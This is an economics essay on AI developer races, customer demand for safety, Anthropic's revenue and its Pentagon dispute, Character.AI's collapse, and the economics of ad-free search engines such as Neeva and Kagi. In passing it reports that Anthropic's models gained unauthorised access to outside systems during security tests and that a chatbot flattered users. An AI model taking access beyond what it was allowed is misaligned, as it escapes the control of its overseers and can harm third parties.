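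Shared harm can also deter firms if they expect to stay in business. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms earn profits continuously and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the better of their two models is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

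Racing together makes both firms' profits grow faster. Suppose their profits would grow by 10% a year at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast. Slowing down to keep pace with safety research means giving up five percentage points of growth. The firms are better off keeping pace together than racing together if racing would carry a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5% a year.

Each firm must still be willing to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low. When the danger is moderate, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, much as in the release model when the first mover keeps 55% of the market. When the danger is high enough, only restraint is stable.

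In this model, greater danger makes firms more careful because the leader can pause without losing its existing profits, its pause reduces the danger, and it can start again if its rival overtakes it. Greater danger does not make firms more careful in Tan's model, where they get one chance at a prize and the loser is left with almost nothing.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the two motives, the wish to win and the neglect of danger to others. In the paper's scenario, three labs move from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they all limit the share of computing power they use for capability research, with the limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%.

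Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap in risk if this is done first. The figure depends on the order of removal because a lab that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The calculation shows how much the wish to win would have to matter if the scenario were right, but it is not evidence that labs race because of the prize.

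### What rivals can see

Restraint is easier to sustain if a firm can tell when its rival has abandoned it. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until they deploy them. A longer delay between development and deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This delay already exists in AI, where companies have stronger models than the ones they sell.

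Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes races more dangerous. For the two hostile teams described earlier, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own skill level, whether or not it also learns the other's. A team that knows the race is close has a stronger reason to cut corners.

The two results are compatible because the firms use what they know differently. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so news about a rival can only tempt or reassure them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and can speed up when a rival does, which discourages the rival from speeding up first. Publishing how capable a model is may therefore do little good unless companies can also see how fast their rivals are moving and respond.

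Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability research immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs publish late and only in part, and publishing also helps foreign competitors.

The models differ in all three of these respects.

| Model | What firms compete for | Who suffers the harm | What firms can see or respond to |
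|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Sales over two periods | The firm responsible, and the public | Whether a released product was safe, but not a rival's test results |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Being first to AGI | Everyone | Nothing, since each firm chooses once |
| Polborn | One prize | Everyone | Nothing, since each player chooses once |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Being first | Everyone | Nothing, their own skill, or everyone's skill |
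| Han and colleagues | A final prize and gains along the way | The careless developer | A rival's last move |
| Tan | Being first | Everyone | Little, since the rival will go ahead anyway |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuing profits | Both firms | Each other's capabilities, at once or after a delay |
| Gan | A prize that favours early arrival | Every lab | Nothing, since each lab fixes its research effort in advance |

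Chatbot advertising is closest to the release model. Sales continue, everybody can see which firms run ads, and a firm that refuses to run them can start later. That firm therefore has little reason to copy a rival before the rival's advantage is obvious.

Safety tests on internal research models are much closer to the dangerous end of the table, because skipping a test could harm everyone and rivals cannot see who has skipped one. A careful company would then have to guess whether its rivals still run their tests when deciding whether to drop its own. If each company wrongly guesses that the others have already dropped their tests, all of them may drop theirs.

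## When the market rewards safety

Most models of AI races barely include customers, but in a real market customers may pay more for a safer product. That depends on whether they can tell which product is safer and whether they would suffer the harm from an unsafe one themselves.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market where only sellers know their quality. Akerlof wrote about used cars, but the same could happen with AI. In an invented example, a well-tested assistant is worth $120 a month to a business and costs $90 to provide. A poorly tested one costs $30 but is worth only $50 because of the trouble it will cause. If half the assistants on sale are well tested and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $85, the average value. Sellers of well-tested assistants can't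 cover their costs, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only poorly tested assistants are left and pay no more than $50. This is a waste, because a well-tested assistant is worth $30 more than it costs and a poorly tested one only $20 more.

In this example, the careful sellers would stay if they made up at least 57% of the market, or if they could prove that they were careful. Akerlof suggested they could do this through guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee is convincing because it would ruin a seller of bad products, but AI companies would struggle to offer one against the worst harms. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

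Buyers can compare some kinds of safety, such as resistance to misuse, which independent benchmarks test. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that these benchmarks support customers' impression that Claude is more secure than its competitors. Rare and severe failures are much harder to compare because evidence about them emerges slowly and, according to Bengio and colleagues, is difficult to assess.

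Sometimes buyers could find out about a drawback but don't think about it. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson asked why competitors don't point it out. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 a night to provide. Guests overlook a $40 parking fee, which is pure profit, so competition pushes the advertised price of a room down to $60. An honest hotel charges $100 with free parking and warns everybody about its rivals' parking fees. The guests who listen then book a $60 room at a rival and park down the street for $10, so the honest hotel has paid for the warning without winning their business.

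An ad-free chatbot company could have the same problem if it warned people that ads might bias a rival's advice. Those who listened could keep using the rival's free version and ignore its product recommendations. A warning should work better if users can't easily avoid the harm while still using the product. For example, someone who learns that a chatbot flatters people may still not notice when it flatters her, so her safest response is to stop using it.

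When a product harms people other than its customers, even perfect information may not lead customers to choose a safer one. If a filter against weapons misuse adds a dollar to the monthly price and spares strangers five dollars' worth of expected harm, a customer who cares only about his own costs will still choose the product without it. Some customers will pay to protect other people, but a company that depends on them has to find enough of them.

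### When customers pay for accidents

Businesses that build products on a language model are often held responsible for its mistakes. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, they blame the agency. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells to several competing businesses of this kind. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to sell.

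A business's cost per unit sold, before the provider's fee, is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b determines how much an imperfect model adds to it. The business collects an amount k of safety data, and the provider collects n. The exponent ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, reduces the value of the provider's data, which is less relevant to any one business. With a higher β (beta), accidents fall faster as safety data grows.

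A safer model lowers a business's costs, which helps it take customers from its rivals. Each business ignores its rivals' losses, so it spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. But competition also leaves each business with fewer sales, so it gains less from lowering its cost per sale. The table uses Tsoy's formulas to show both effects when the businesses' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and the provider has not already done enough training for everybody.

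| Number of competing businesses | Safety data behind each product, compared with a market of two | Compared with the level that maximises industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 15% more |
| 5 | 83% | 53% more |
| 10 | 67% | 100% more |

Competing businesses spend more on safety than they would if they set their safety budgets together. Adding competitors can still make each product less safe.

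The provider has a weaker incentive. Suppose it could spend $6 million on training that would save each of ten customers $1 million. The customers would be willing to pay for it together, but each negotiates alone. If each hands over half of its savings, the provider collects only $5 million and skips the training. Under Tsoy's formulas, a provider that captures half the benefit may collect only about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry (with ρ = 0.5, flat fees, and customers who also do some training). If customers leave all the training to the provider, their rivalry can instead increase its spending, because each pays more to avoid being the only one without the model.

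Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. Moving existing liability from the businesses to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the liability mainly reduces profits, which leaves less money for safety.

In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several providers, fees fall but safety spending stays the same. The lower fees could still put a careful provider out of business if it is near the minimum viable scale.

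The model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency loses nothing if the AI it uses also helps a stranger make a weapon, so it won't pay the provider to prevent that.

### Newcomers with less to lose

A large AI company also has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to be careful. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that the same pressure can help less careful firms enter the market. In their model, an established company and a newcomer each train a model on examples that teach either performance or safety. Each company uses as many performance examples as it can without causing a scandal. The newcomer can use a larger share, because the public and regulators watch it less closely. The established company's product is therefore safer but somewhat worse at what customers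 want.

Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how much data the newcomer needs to match the established company's performance. A finite amount is enough, even if the established company has infinite data. With settings based on real language models, the amount the newcomer needs at first grows in proportion to the established company's data. It then grows more slowly, by a factor of 5.6 for each tenfold increase in the established company's data, and eventually stops growing.

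The newcomer's advantage depends on the gap between its standard and the established company's. If the established company has unlimited data, halving that gap multiplies the amount of data the newcomer needs by about eight, or by about fifteen or more when the gap is already small. Holding newcomers to nearly the same standard would therefore protect careful companies, but it would also protect large companies from competition.

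In this model, customers choose on performance alone. If some would pay extra for safety, the established company would lose fewer customers to the newcomer. But public pressure on a few famous companies may do little to make the whole market safer if customers can switch to a firm that nobody is watching.

### What Anthropic's customers bought

Anthropic is a good test of whether safety sells, because it has made safety part of its brand and has had to publish its accounts. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In the third quarter it took in another $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Anthropic refuses to sell ads, but its third-quarter revenue amounts to about $67 billion a year, close to the $70 billion that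 OpenAI, which does sell ads, would have reported in October under Anthropic's accounting method.

The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) estimates that businesses supply 80% of Anthropic's revenue. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI has disputed the Menlo Ventures surveys that put Anthropic ahead among businesses, but the companies' own reports to investors also put Anthropic ahead. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was earning $3.1 billion from software developers and businesses that connect their programs to its models, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI.

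There is some evidence that safety helped Anthropic win customers. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at Salesforce, told Kahn that customers pushed his company towards Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. The pressure came especially from finance and health care, where a leak or an invented answer may seriously harm a business. Tsoy's model predicts this kind of demand. Kate Jensen, who used to run Anthropic's sales, said many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they asked. Safety in this sense means reliability, which rivals have a selfish reason to match.

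Most of the customers in Kahn's account chose Claude for other reasons. The design company Figma picked it for a new product because it wrote good code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some of its office software to Claude because Claude was better at spreadsheets and slides. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes.

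Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Distribution through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft also helped, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through them. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports an early 2026 survey of 820 decision makers, who most often measured success with AI by higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). Futurum also sees buyers paying more attention to reliability and security.

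Anthropic's revenue grew by roughly 150% in the second quarter, but growth slowed sharply in the third. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on a strong new model from OpenAI and several versions of Claude that people disliked. If customers had been paying mainly for safety, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. This is only weak evidence that they were paying for something else, because seasonal demand and customers' concerns about data retention may also have contributed to the slowdown.

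Claude also may not be much safer than its rivals. Barnes (2026), in *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, acknowledges the company's efforts but sees "troubling questions" about its products. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, criticises observers for judging Anthropic leniently by comparison with other companies. Anthropic itself disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests.

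The objection is strongest when applied to how fast Anthropic develops AI. Mowshowitz thinks the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and notes that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. It is therefore competing much as its rivals are on the practice where a careless firm could gain the most.

Anthropic's limits on use seem to cost it real money. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for the first nine months. Turning all such customers away would mean giving up a larger share of its revenue than OpenAI was earning from ads before the holidays. The estimate also shows that Anthropic didn't catch a good deal of misuse at first.

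On this evidence, capability explains most of Anthropic's growth, and safety helped win customers who would themselves have borne the losses from accidents. There is no sign that many customers chose Claude to protect other people. Still, Anthropic's precautions have not stopped it from becoming one of the largest AI companies, which is evidence against the view that careful firms always lose.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

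The American government punished Anthropic for one of its precautions. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

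The courts have disagreed about this. In August, Nolan reports, a district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the label over one judge's dissent, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

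The Pentagon contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, which is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. But other customers might also leave, for instance because they sell to the government themselves. Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. It also warned investors that customers might delay or drop purchases however the case ends. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began, so any losses were small compared with the growth in demand, although revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute.

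In this case the buyer wanted the less safe product. The people the government watches have no part in the sale, so the harm to them is external, while the government gains from having fewer limits. Other companies' recklessness had not deterred the Pentagon either. In July 2025 it gave xAI a contract while the company's chatbot, Grok, was making headlines for a pornographic companion and for calling itself Adolf Hitler.

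Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had thousands of business customers. A company that depended on defence work would have found it much harder to refuse, and a rival willing to accept the terms could have taken its place.

### Harms that come back to the seller

A less safe practice can also become expensive later, if the people it harms sue or customers lose trust. Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, is the clearest case so far in AI. It opened to the public in September 2022, and about six months later investors valued it at $1 billion. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company, and other families later sued too. In late 2025 the company stopped letting minors have open-ended chats with its characters.

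Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of its former billion-dollar valuation. A court still has to approve the sale.

That is a severe punishment, but some of the people who had profited escaped it. In August 2024, before the boy's mother sued, Google hired the founders and paid for a licence in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal. The deal also bought out the early investors. The service is due to keep running under its new owner.

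xAI launched its companion nine months after the first lawsuit, so the lawsuits did not deter every rival. They also may not have been the only cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy, since the company had lost its founders and was competing with much larger chatbot companies.

Large companies often survive worse scandals. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* argues that cutting corners is often a competitive strategy, and gives Volkswagen and Boeing as examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. The scandal cost it more than €30 billion, but in 2016 it overtook Toyota to become the world's largest carmaker by sales. Most of the people who breathed the extra pollution had not bought the cars, so customers had little personal reason to leave.

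Boeing's customers had more reason to leave. Two crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and investigators traced them to a flawed flight control system. By the manufacturers' own counts, Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 aircraft in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while Airbus's rose from 800 to 863. Airbus stayed ahead for years. It could benefit from the scandal because it was already selling a comparable plane. Boeing is still a huge company, partly because Airbus could not build enough aircraft to meet demand.

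Volkswagen and Boeing are also a biased sample, because people forget companies that a scandal destroyed, such as Takata, which went bankrupt in 2017 after making defective airbags.

A scandal can even hurt careful firms if buyers can't tell them apart from careless ones. In the earlier example of AI assistants, suppose that 60% of the products are careful. Buyers will pay up to $92, just enough to keep the careful sellers in business. Then, after an accident, buyers decide that a careless assistant is worth $40, not $50. They will now pay at most $88, so the careful sellers leave and the careless ones stay. If buyers instead learn from the accident which sellers are careless, the careful ones can charge more.

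Delay also weakens deterrence. Suppose a less safe practice earns $1 billion a year, the company has a 50% chance of getting caught, and it values money 10% less for each year it has to wait. If the penalty comes after one year, it must be $2 billion to cancel the expected profit up to then. If it comes after seven years, as it did at Volkswagen, the penalty must be about $19 billion.

Even a huge penalty does not help a careful rival that has already closed. In the two-firm model, the careful firm became too small for customers to consider after about ten years with φ = 1, but after just over two years with φ = 1.5. Character.AI went bankrupt four years after it opened, and Volkswagen's cheating came out after seven. A punishment after four or seven years would come in time with φ = 1, but with φ = 1.5 customers would no longer have a safer firm to switch to.

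## Ad-free search engines

Web search is the closest precedent for a chatbot company that refuses to sell ads. Nearly all large search engines have relied on advertising for more than 25 years, and a few small ones have tried to do without it.

### Google's change of mind

In 1998, Stanford graduate students Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page presented a prototype called Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they warned that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" at the expense of users. Google's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that an engine that sold phone ads could justify such a result to its advertisers. They thought users would rarely notice the bias because even experts find search engines hard to evaluate. They wanted at least one competitive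 engine to be open about its methods and remain in academia.

Google started selling ads two years later. By then it had investors who expected a return, and its main rivals already sold ads. The same founders still ran the firm, so this was adaptation, though Google's approach was milder than that of some competitors. GoTo.com sold places in the search results themselves, while Google labelled its ads and kept them apart from the results. Google took in over $146 billion with ads in 2021, but nobody can know whether it would have failed without them.

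Much of what outsiders know about this business comes from an antitrust case that the US Justice Department and a group of states brought against Google in 2020. The US District Court for the District of Columbia held in its *Memorandum Opinion* (August 2024) that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

The opinion gives an example of the conflict of interest that Brin and Page described. Apple's Safari browser sometimes suggests a link while the user is still typing, so that she can skip Google's results page. This saves her time, but Google loses a chance to show ads. When the two companies renegotiated their contract in 2016, Google insisted on a clause requiring Apple's use of its search engine to remain "substantially similar". Google said it wanted to stop Apple from diverting the most profitable searches to sites such as Amazon. The clause clearly shows Google's incentive,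 but the court found no evidence that it had held Apple back, so it is unclear whether users were harmed.

### Neeva's short life

Sridhar Ramaswamy, who led Google's advertising products until 2018, also stopped believing in ad-supported search. In a statement that the Nebraska Attorney General has posted among the legal exhibits, he says he now thinks ads make search worse. He wrote the statement while running a competitor, Neeva, which he had founded with Vivek Raghunathan, another former Google employee. Neeva showed no ads and planned to make money from subscriptions.

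Because Neeva ran no ads, it could build features that would have cost an ad-funded engine money. One of them, FastTap, gave people answers as they typed, so they often didn't need a results page. Neeva argued that it could offer this because its subscribers were its only customers.

Neeva began a limited trial in June 2020, and Ramaswamy told AdExchanger that it had about 10,000 users before the public launch. Neeva opened to Americans in June 2021 at $4.95 a month. ArnoldIT's *How about That Subscription Web Search Model?* (2022) relays an interview in which Ramaswamy said that a third of the people who took the free trial had subscribed. Their favourite feature was the peaceful, ad-free screen. Neeva added a free tier in 2022 and hoped that about 5% of its free users would pay.

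The only available figure for Neeva's total audience is weak. Webiators, a software seller whose blog gets Neeva's launch date wrong, put it at more than 600,000 users, most of them on the free plan. If 5% of those users had paid the full price, Neeva would have earned about $1.8 million a year. At an invented figure of $200,000 each, its 50 staff would have cost $10 million a year, before any spending on computers. To cover that sum with 5% of users paying, Neeva would have needed about 3.4 million users.

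Investors, including the venture capital firm Greylock, covered the gap. Ramaswamy testified that Neeva needed two substantial rounds of venture funding. Neeva spent some of the money on reducing its dependence on Microsoft. At first it licensed Microsoft's Bing search technology for every search, but by 2022 it was answering about 60% of queries with its own systems. In January 2023 it launched AI-written answers with citations, a few weeks before Microsoft announced its own.

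Neeva closed its ad-free search engine despite having good technology. According to Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine*, the company set 2 June 2023 as the closing date and blamed too few users, the rise of generative AI and a poor economic climate. The data company Snowflake bought what was left of Neeva.

### Trying and paying

Neeva said in its closing statement that persuading people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine. People had to change their default settings, and many did not know the difference between a search engine and a browser.

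The founders had reasons to tell the story this way. It blames the way people reach search engines, which Google largely controlled, rather than their own business model. Ramaswamy later testified for the government, which built much of its case around startups like this one, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googler’s Search Startup Became Antitrust Cautionary Tale* (2023) reported.

The rough numbers still support the first half of the claim. If all 600,000 users were American adults, about one adult in 430 had tried Neeva, while the company hoped that one free user in 20 would pay. The second half is less convincing. The third of trial users who subscribed had gone looking for a private, ad-free search engine, which few people do. Even if Neeva had met its 5% target, 95% of the people who liked the product enough to use it would not have paid five dollars a month.

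Neeva's five-dollar service also competed with free ad blockers, which let anyone with a desktop computer use Google without most of the ads. The guests in Gabaix and Laibson's model of hotel pricing similarly avoid the hotel's parking fee when they book the cheap room and park down the street.

### The loop that ads pay for

The US District Court described search as a loop with five steps. Data about what users type and click improves the results. Better results attract more users, and the same data makes ads more relevant. More users attract more advertisers, who bring in more revenue. The search engine then spends that revenue on improvements and on payments for default placement, which bring it more users and more data.

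Google is far ahead at each step. These were the shares of American searches in 2020:

| Search engine | All devices | Mobile devices |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 89.2% | 94.9% |
| Bing | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Yahoo | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| DuckDuckGo | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Others | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Google's share was 80% in 2009. One of its main ranking systems learns from 13 months of users' clicks, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data. In a sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

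An ad-free engine can take part in the first two steps but mostly can't take part in the last. Google pays browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers a share of the ad revenue from searches that start on their products. In return, they make Google the default and agree not to preload a rival. These payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times Google's other search costs combined.

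Google paid Apple alone about $20 billion for 2022, or less than $20 for each of the more than a billion iPhones in use. If one user in 20 had paid the full price, Neeva would have collected about $3 per user per year, so even giving Apple all of it would have been a lower offer than Google's.

Refusing ads saves a search engine some money, but Google's search ads earned many times what they cost in 2020. Google spent $11.1 billion that year on running its search advertising business, compared with $8.4 billion on the search engine itself.

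Selling ads would not have been enough to become a browser's default search engine either. Microsoft sold ads, had invested nearly $100 billion in search over two decades, and had matched Google's quality on desktop computers. But Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Apple would not have switched to Bing at any price. The court concluded that no newcomer could hope to outbid Google even for Firefox, which had about 10% of the desktop browser market.

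### How much worse Google could get

In 2020 Google made its search results worse for about three months to see what would happen. It weakened parts of its ranking system, which lowered the quality of results twice as much as removing all of Wikipedia would. Revenue fell by 0.66% to 0.99%. The court treated this as direct evidence of monopoly power, because a firm with real competitors would expect to lose more.

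The test lasted three months, which may be too short for people to give up on a search engine. A Google executive also testified that a much larger drop in quality could drive away disproportionately more users.

Still, the result is discouraging for a careful rival, because if Google loses so few searches by getting noticeably worse, a competitor will not gain many by being slightly better. On Google's 2021 revenue, the loss would be $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, which is a rough price for the bias that Brin and Page worried about. Placing ads in a way that hurt quality as much would pay for itself if it raised revenue by a little over 1%.

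### Paying people to try another engine

Writing for Google, Mulholland (2023) said in *Key takeaways from the Search trial* that people use Google because it is helpful. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026; working paper 2025) tested this against other explanations in a field experiment. They recruited Americans who used a desktop or laptop, recorded their searches through a browser extension, and followed 1,461 of them for two months in the spring of 2024. Almost all used Google at the start.

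The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to four groups. A control group carried on as before. An active-choice group had to choose a search engine and received instructions for setting it up. A third group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a search engine. The fourth group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back.

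| Group | Bing's share of searches near the end of the experiment |
|---|---|
| Control | About 1% |
| Active choice | 2.5% |
| Paid for two weeks, then asked to choose | 22% |
| Paid for two days, then left alone | About 40% |

The shares in the two paid groups include people who turned down the money.

Active choice changed almost nothing, so most people were using Google because they believed it was better, not just because changing the settings was too much trouble. But many had never given Bing a proper try. Of those who switched to Bing for $10, a third kept it when the payments ended, and two thirds of those who kept it said they did so because it was better than they had expected.

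Inattention explains much of the difference between the two paid groups. Of the people still using Bing two months after their two paid days, 38% said they wanted to, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their search engine. Google found similar inattention in a small 2015 study, in which it secretly switched 26 iPhone users from Google to Bing and 12 did not notice.

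Hardly anybody chose Bing without having used it, even though it is free and well known. This is good evidence for Neeva's claim that getting people to try a search engine for the first time is the hard part. An unknown startup would have found that even harder.

The experiment also tested how much people value having fewer ads. For about half of the people who could earn $10 over two weeks, the extension removed most of the ads from Bing without telling them. They were no more likely to stay with Bing than the rest of the $10 group. Allcott and colleagues' estimates imply that removing the ads was worth at most about 5 cents per two weeks to the average user, far less than the $2.28 that Neeva's subscription cost for the same period.

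People who do not know that their ads have been removed may value the change less than people who chose an ad-free product. A fault in the extension may also have affected some participants. Even so, the gap between 5 cents and $2.28 suggests that only an unusual minority would have paid for Neeva.

The model predicts that Bing's share of desktop searches would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were. Google would still have about three quarters of the market, so on these estimates its share depends more on its quality than on being the default. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise Bing's share by 39 percentage points, but would leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who much prefer Google would never switch back.

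### How much the data matters

The court thought Google's store of user data was one of the main barriers to competition. Google disputed this. Its expert retrained several ranking systems on roughly as much data as Bing has and attributed only 2.9% of the difference in quality to data. The court gave the test little weight, partly because Google had never acted on the result and kept paying to store enormous amounts of data. The court also pointed out that Google had needed years of user data to design those systems.

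Allcott and colleagues studied Bing's records and reached a conclusion closer to Google's. They tracked how often people clicked the first result for new search phrases as more people searched for the same thing. They estimate that with as much data as Google, Bing would raise that rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. That would also limit what Bing could gain from the court's later order that Google share some data with rivals. They call this part of their work speculative. One of the team has been a litigation consultant for Google, and three others used to work at Microsoft Research.

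The two views are easier to reconcile for a firm as small as Neeva. More data adds little for Bing, which already has a great deal, but witnesses at the trial said that small amounts help most when an engine is new and has almost none. Neeva partly made up for its lack of data by licensing Bing's results and using AI for tasks such as correcting spelling, but Ramaswamy testified that clicks were still very useful for ranking pages.

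### DuckDuckGo and Kagi

Two small search engines with stricter policies than Google's have lasted longer than Neeva. DuckDuckGo, founded in 2008, gets most of its results and ads from Microsoft. DuckDuckGo matches each ad to the words of the current search and keeps no record of who is searching. Its founder testified that if it receives a hundred searches for pictures of cats, the company does not know whether they came from a hundred people or one. The company has said it has been profitable since 2014, and in 2021 it said its revenue was more than $100 million a year.

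DuckDuckGo's compromise has kept it in business, but its share was only about 2% after 12 years. Google considered copying DuckDuckGo's privacy features several times. In 2019 Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, wrote that DuckDuckGo's noise about privacy was no reason to change the product without evidence of an effect on Google's users. Google continued to store 18 months of a user's history by default, although 74% of people in one survey wanted it to keep less than a year's worth. The court did not treat this as proof of monopoly power, since people may be willing to give up some privacy for better results.

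DuckDuckGo's experience counts against the idea of a race to the top. The company showed that a search engine could make money without tracking people, but the market leader waited for proof that it was losing users.

Kagi, which opened to the public in 2022, is closer to what Neeva wanted to be. It shows no ads and charges $10 a month for unlimited searches, twice Neeva's price. By its own count, it passed 50,000 members in mid-2025. If all of them had paid for that plan, Kagi's revenue would have been $6 million a year, which is tiny beside Google's but more than three times the estimate for Neeva.

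Kagi buys many of its results from other search engines, and its founder funded its early years himself. It therefore had lower costs than a company building its own index of the web, and no venture capitalists expecting it to grow. The number of subscribers an ad-free search engine needs to survive depends heavily on such choices. Fifty thousand subscribers can support a small firm that buys most of its results, but we estimated earlier that they could not have covered Neeva's payroll.

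Fortune reported that Google's share of the search market slipped below 90% at the end of 2024 for the first time in 15 years, and named ChatGPT as the main cause. ChatGPT had no ads then, but people used it because it gave a different kind of answer, not because it was ad-free.

### Why Neeva closed

Google told the court that Neeva failed because of its subscription model. The court called this "not the full story" and said that poor access to distribution had contributed significantly. One way to weigh the two explanations is to ask whether Neeva would have survived without the subscription model, and whether it would have survived with better access to distribution.

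If Neeva had sold ads, perhaps Microsoft's, as DuckDuckGo does, it would still have had no chance of becoming the default on an iPhone, since Bing had none. But it would have earned more from its users. If they had searched as often as other Americans and brought in as much per search as DuckDuckGo's users, Neeva would have made very roughly $11 million a year from ads, compared with $1.8 million from subscriptions. That might have covered its wages, though some users would have left, since they had come to get away from ads.

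Ending Google's exclusive contracts in 2021 would probably not have saved Neeva by 2023. Neeva could not get onto the list of alternative search engines in most browsers. That would have been easier without the contracts, but being on the list would have helped only a little, judging by how few people chose Bing in the active-choice group. The defaults would probably have gone to a richer company such as Microsoft. Google also has about 80% of searches on Windows computers, where Microsoft's own browser comes with Bing as the default.

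Habit is the largest cause. If 1% of American adults had got used to Neeva, and 5% of those had paid, it would have earned about $7.7 million a year, close to the hypothetical wage bill. The contracts partly caused this habit, because for more than a decade they had kept most people from trying anything but Google. The refusal to sell ads did less to keep Neeva small, but it left the company unable to support itself with a small audience.

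### Where search differs from AI

Neeva entered a market in which Google already had nearly 90% of searches, a famous name and two decades of data. Its closure is therefore better evidence of how much a head start matters than of what happens when one of two similar firms gains a small edge by selling ads. Anthropic never faced a rival with such a large head start, and its business customers compare products more carefully than most people compare search engines.

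Ads are also a mild harm to users, who can scroll past them, block them or pay to avoid them. If most people will pay only a few cents to avoid ads themselves, they seem unlikely to pay much for safeguards that protect strangers. A careful AI company may therefore have a harder time selling those safeguards than Neeva had selling ad-free search.

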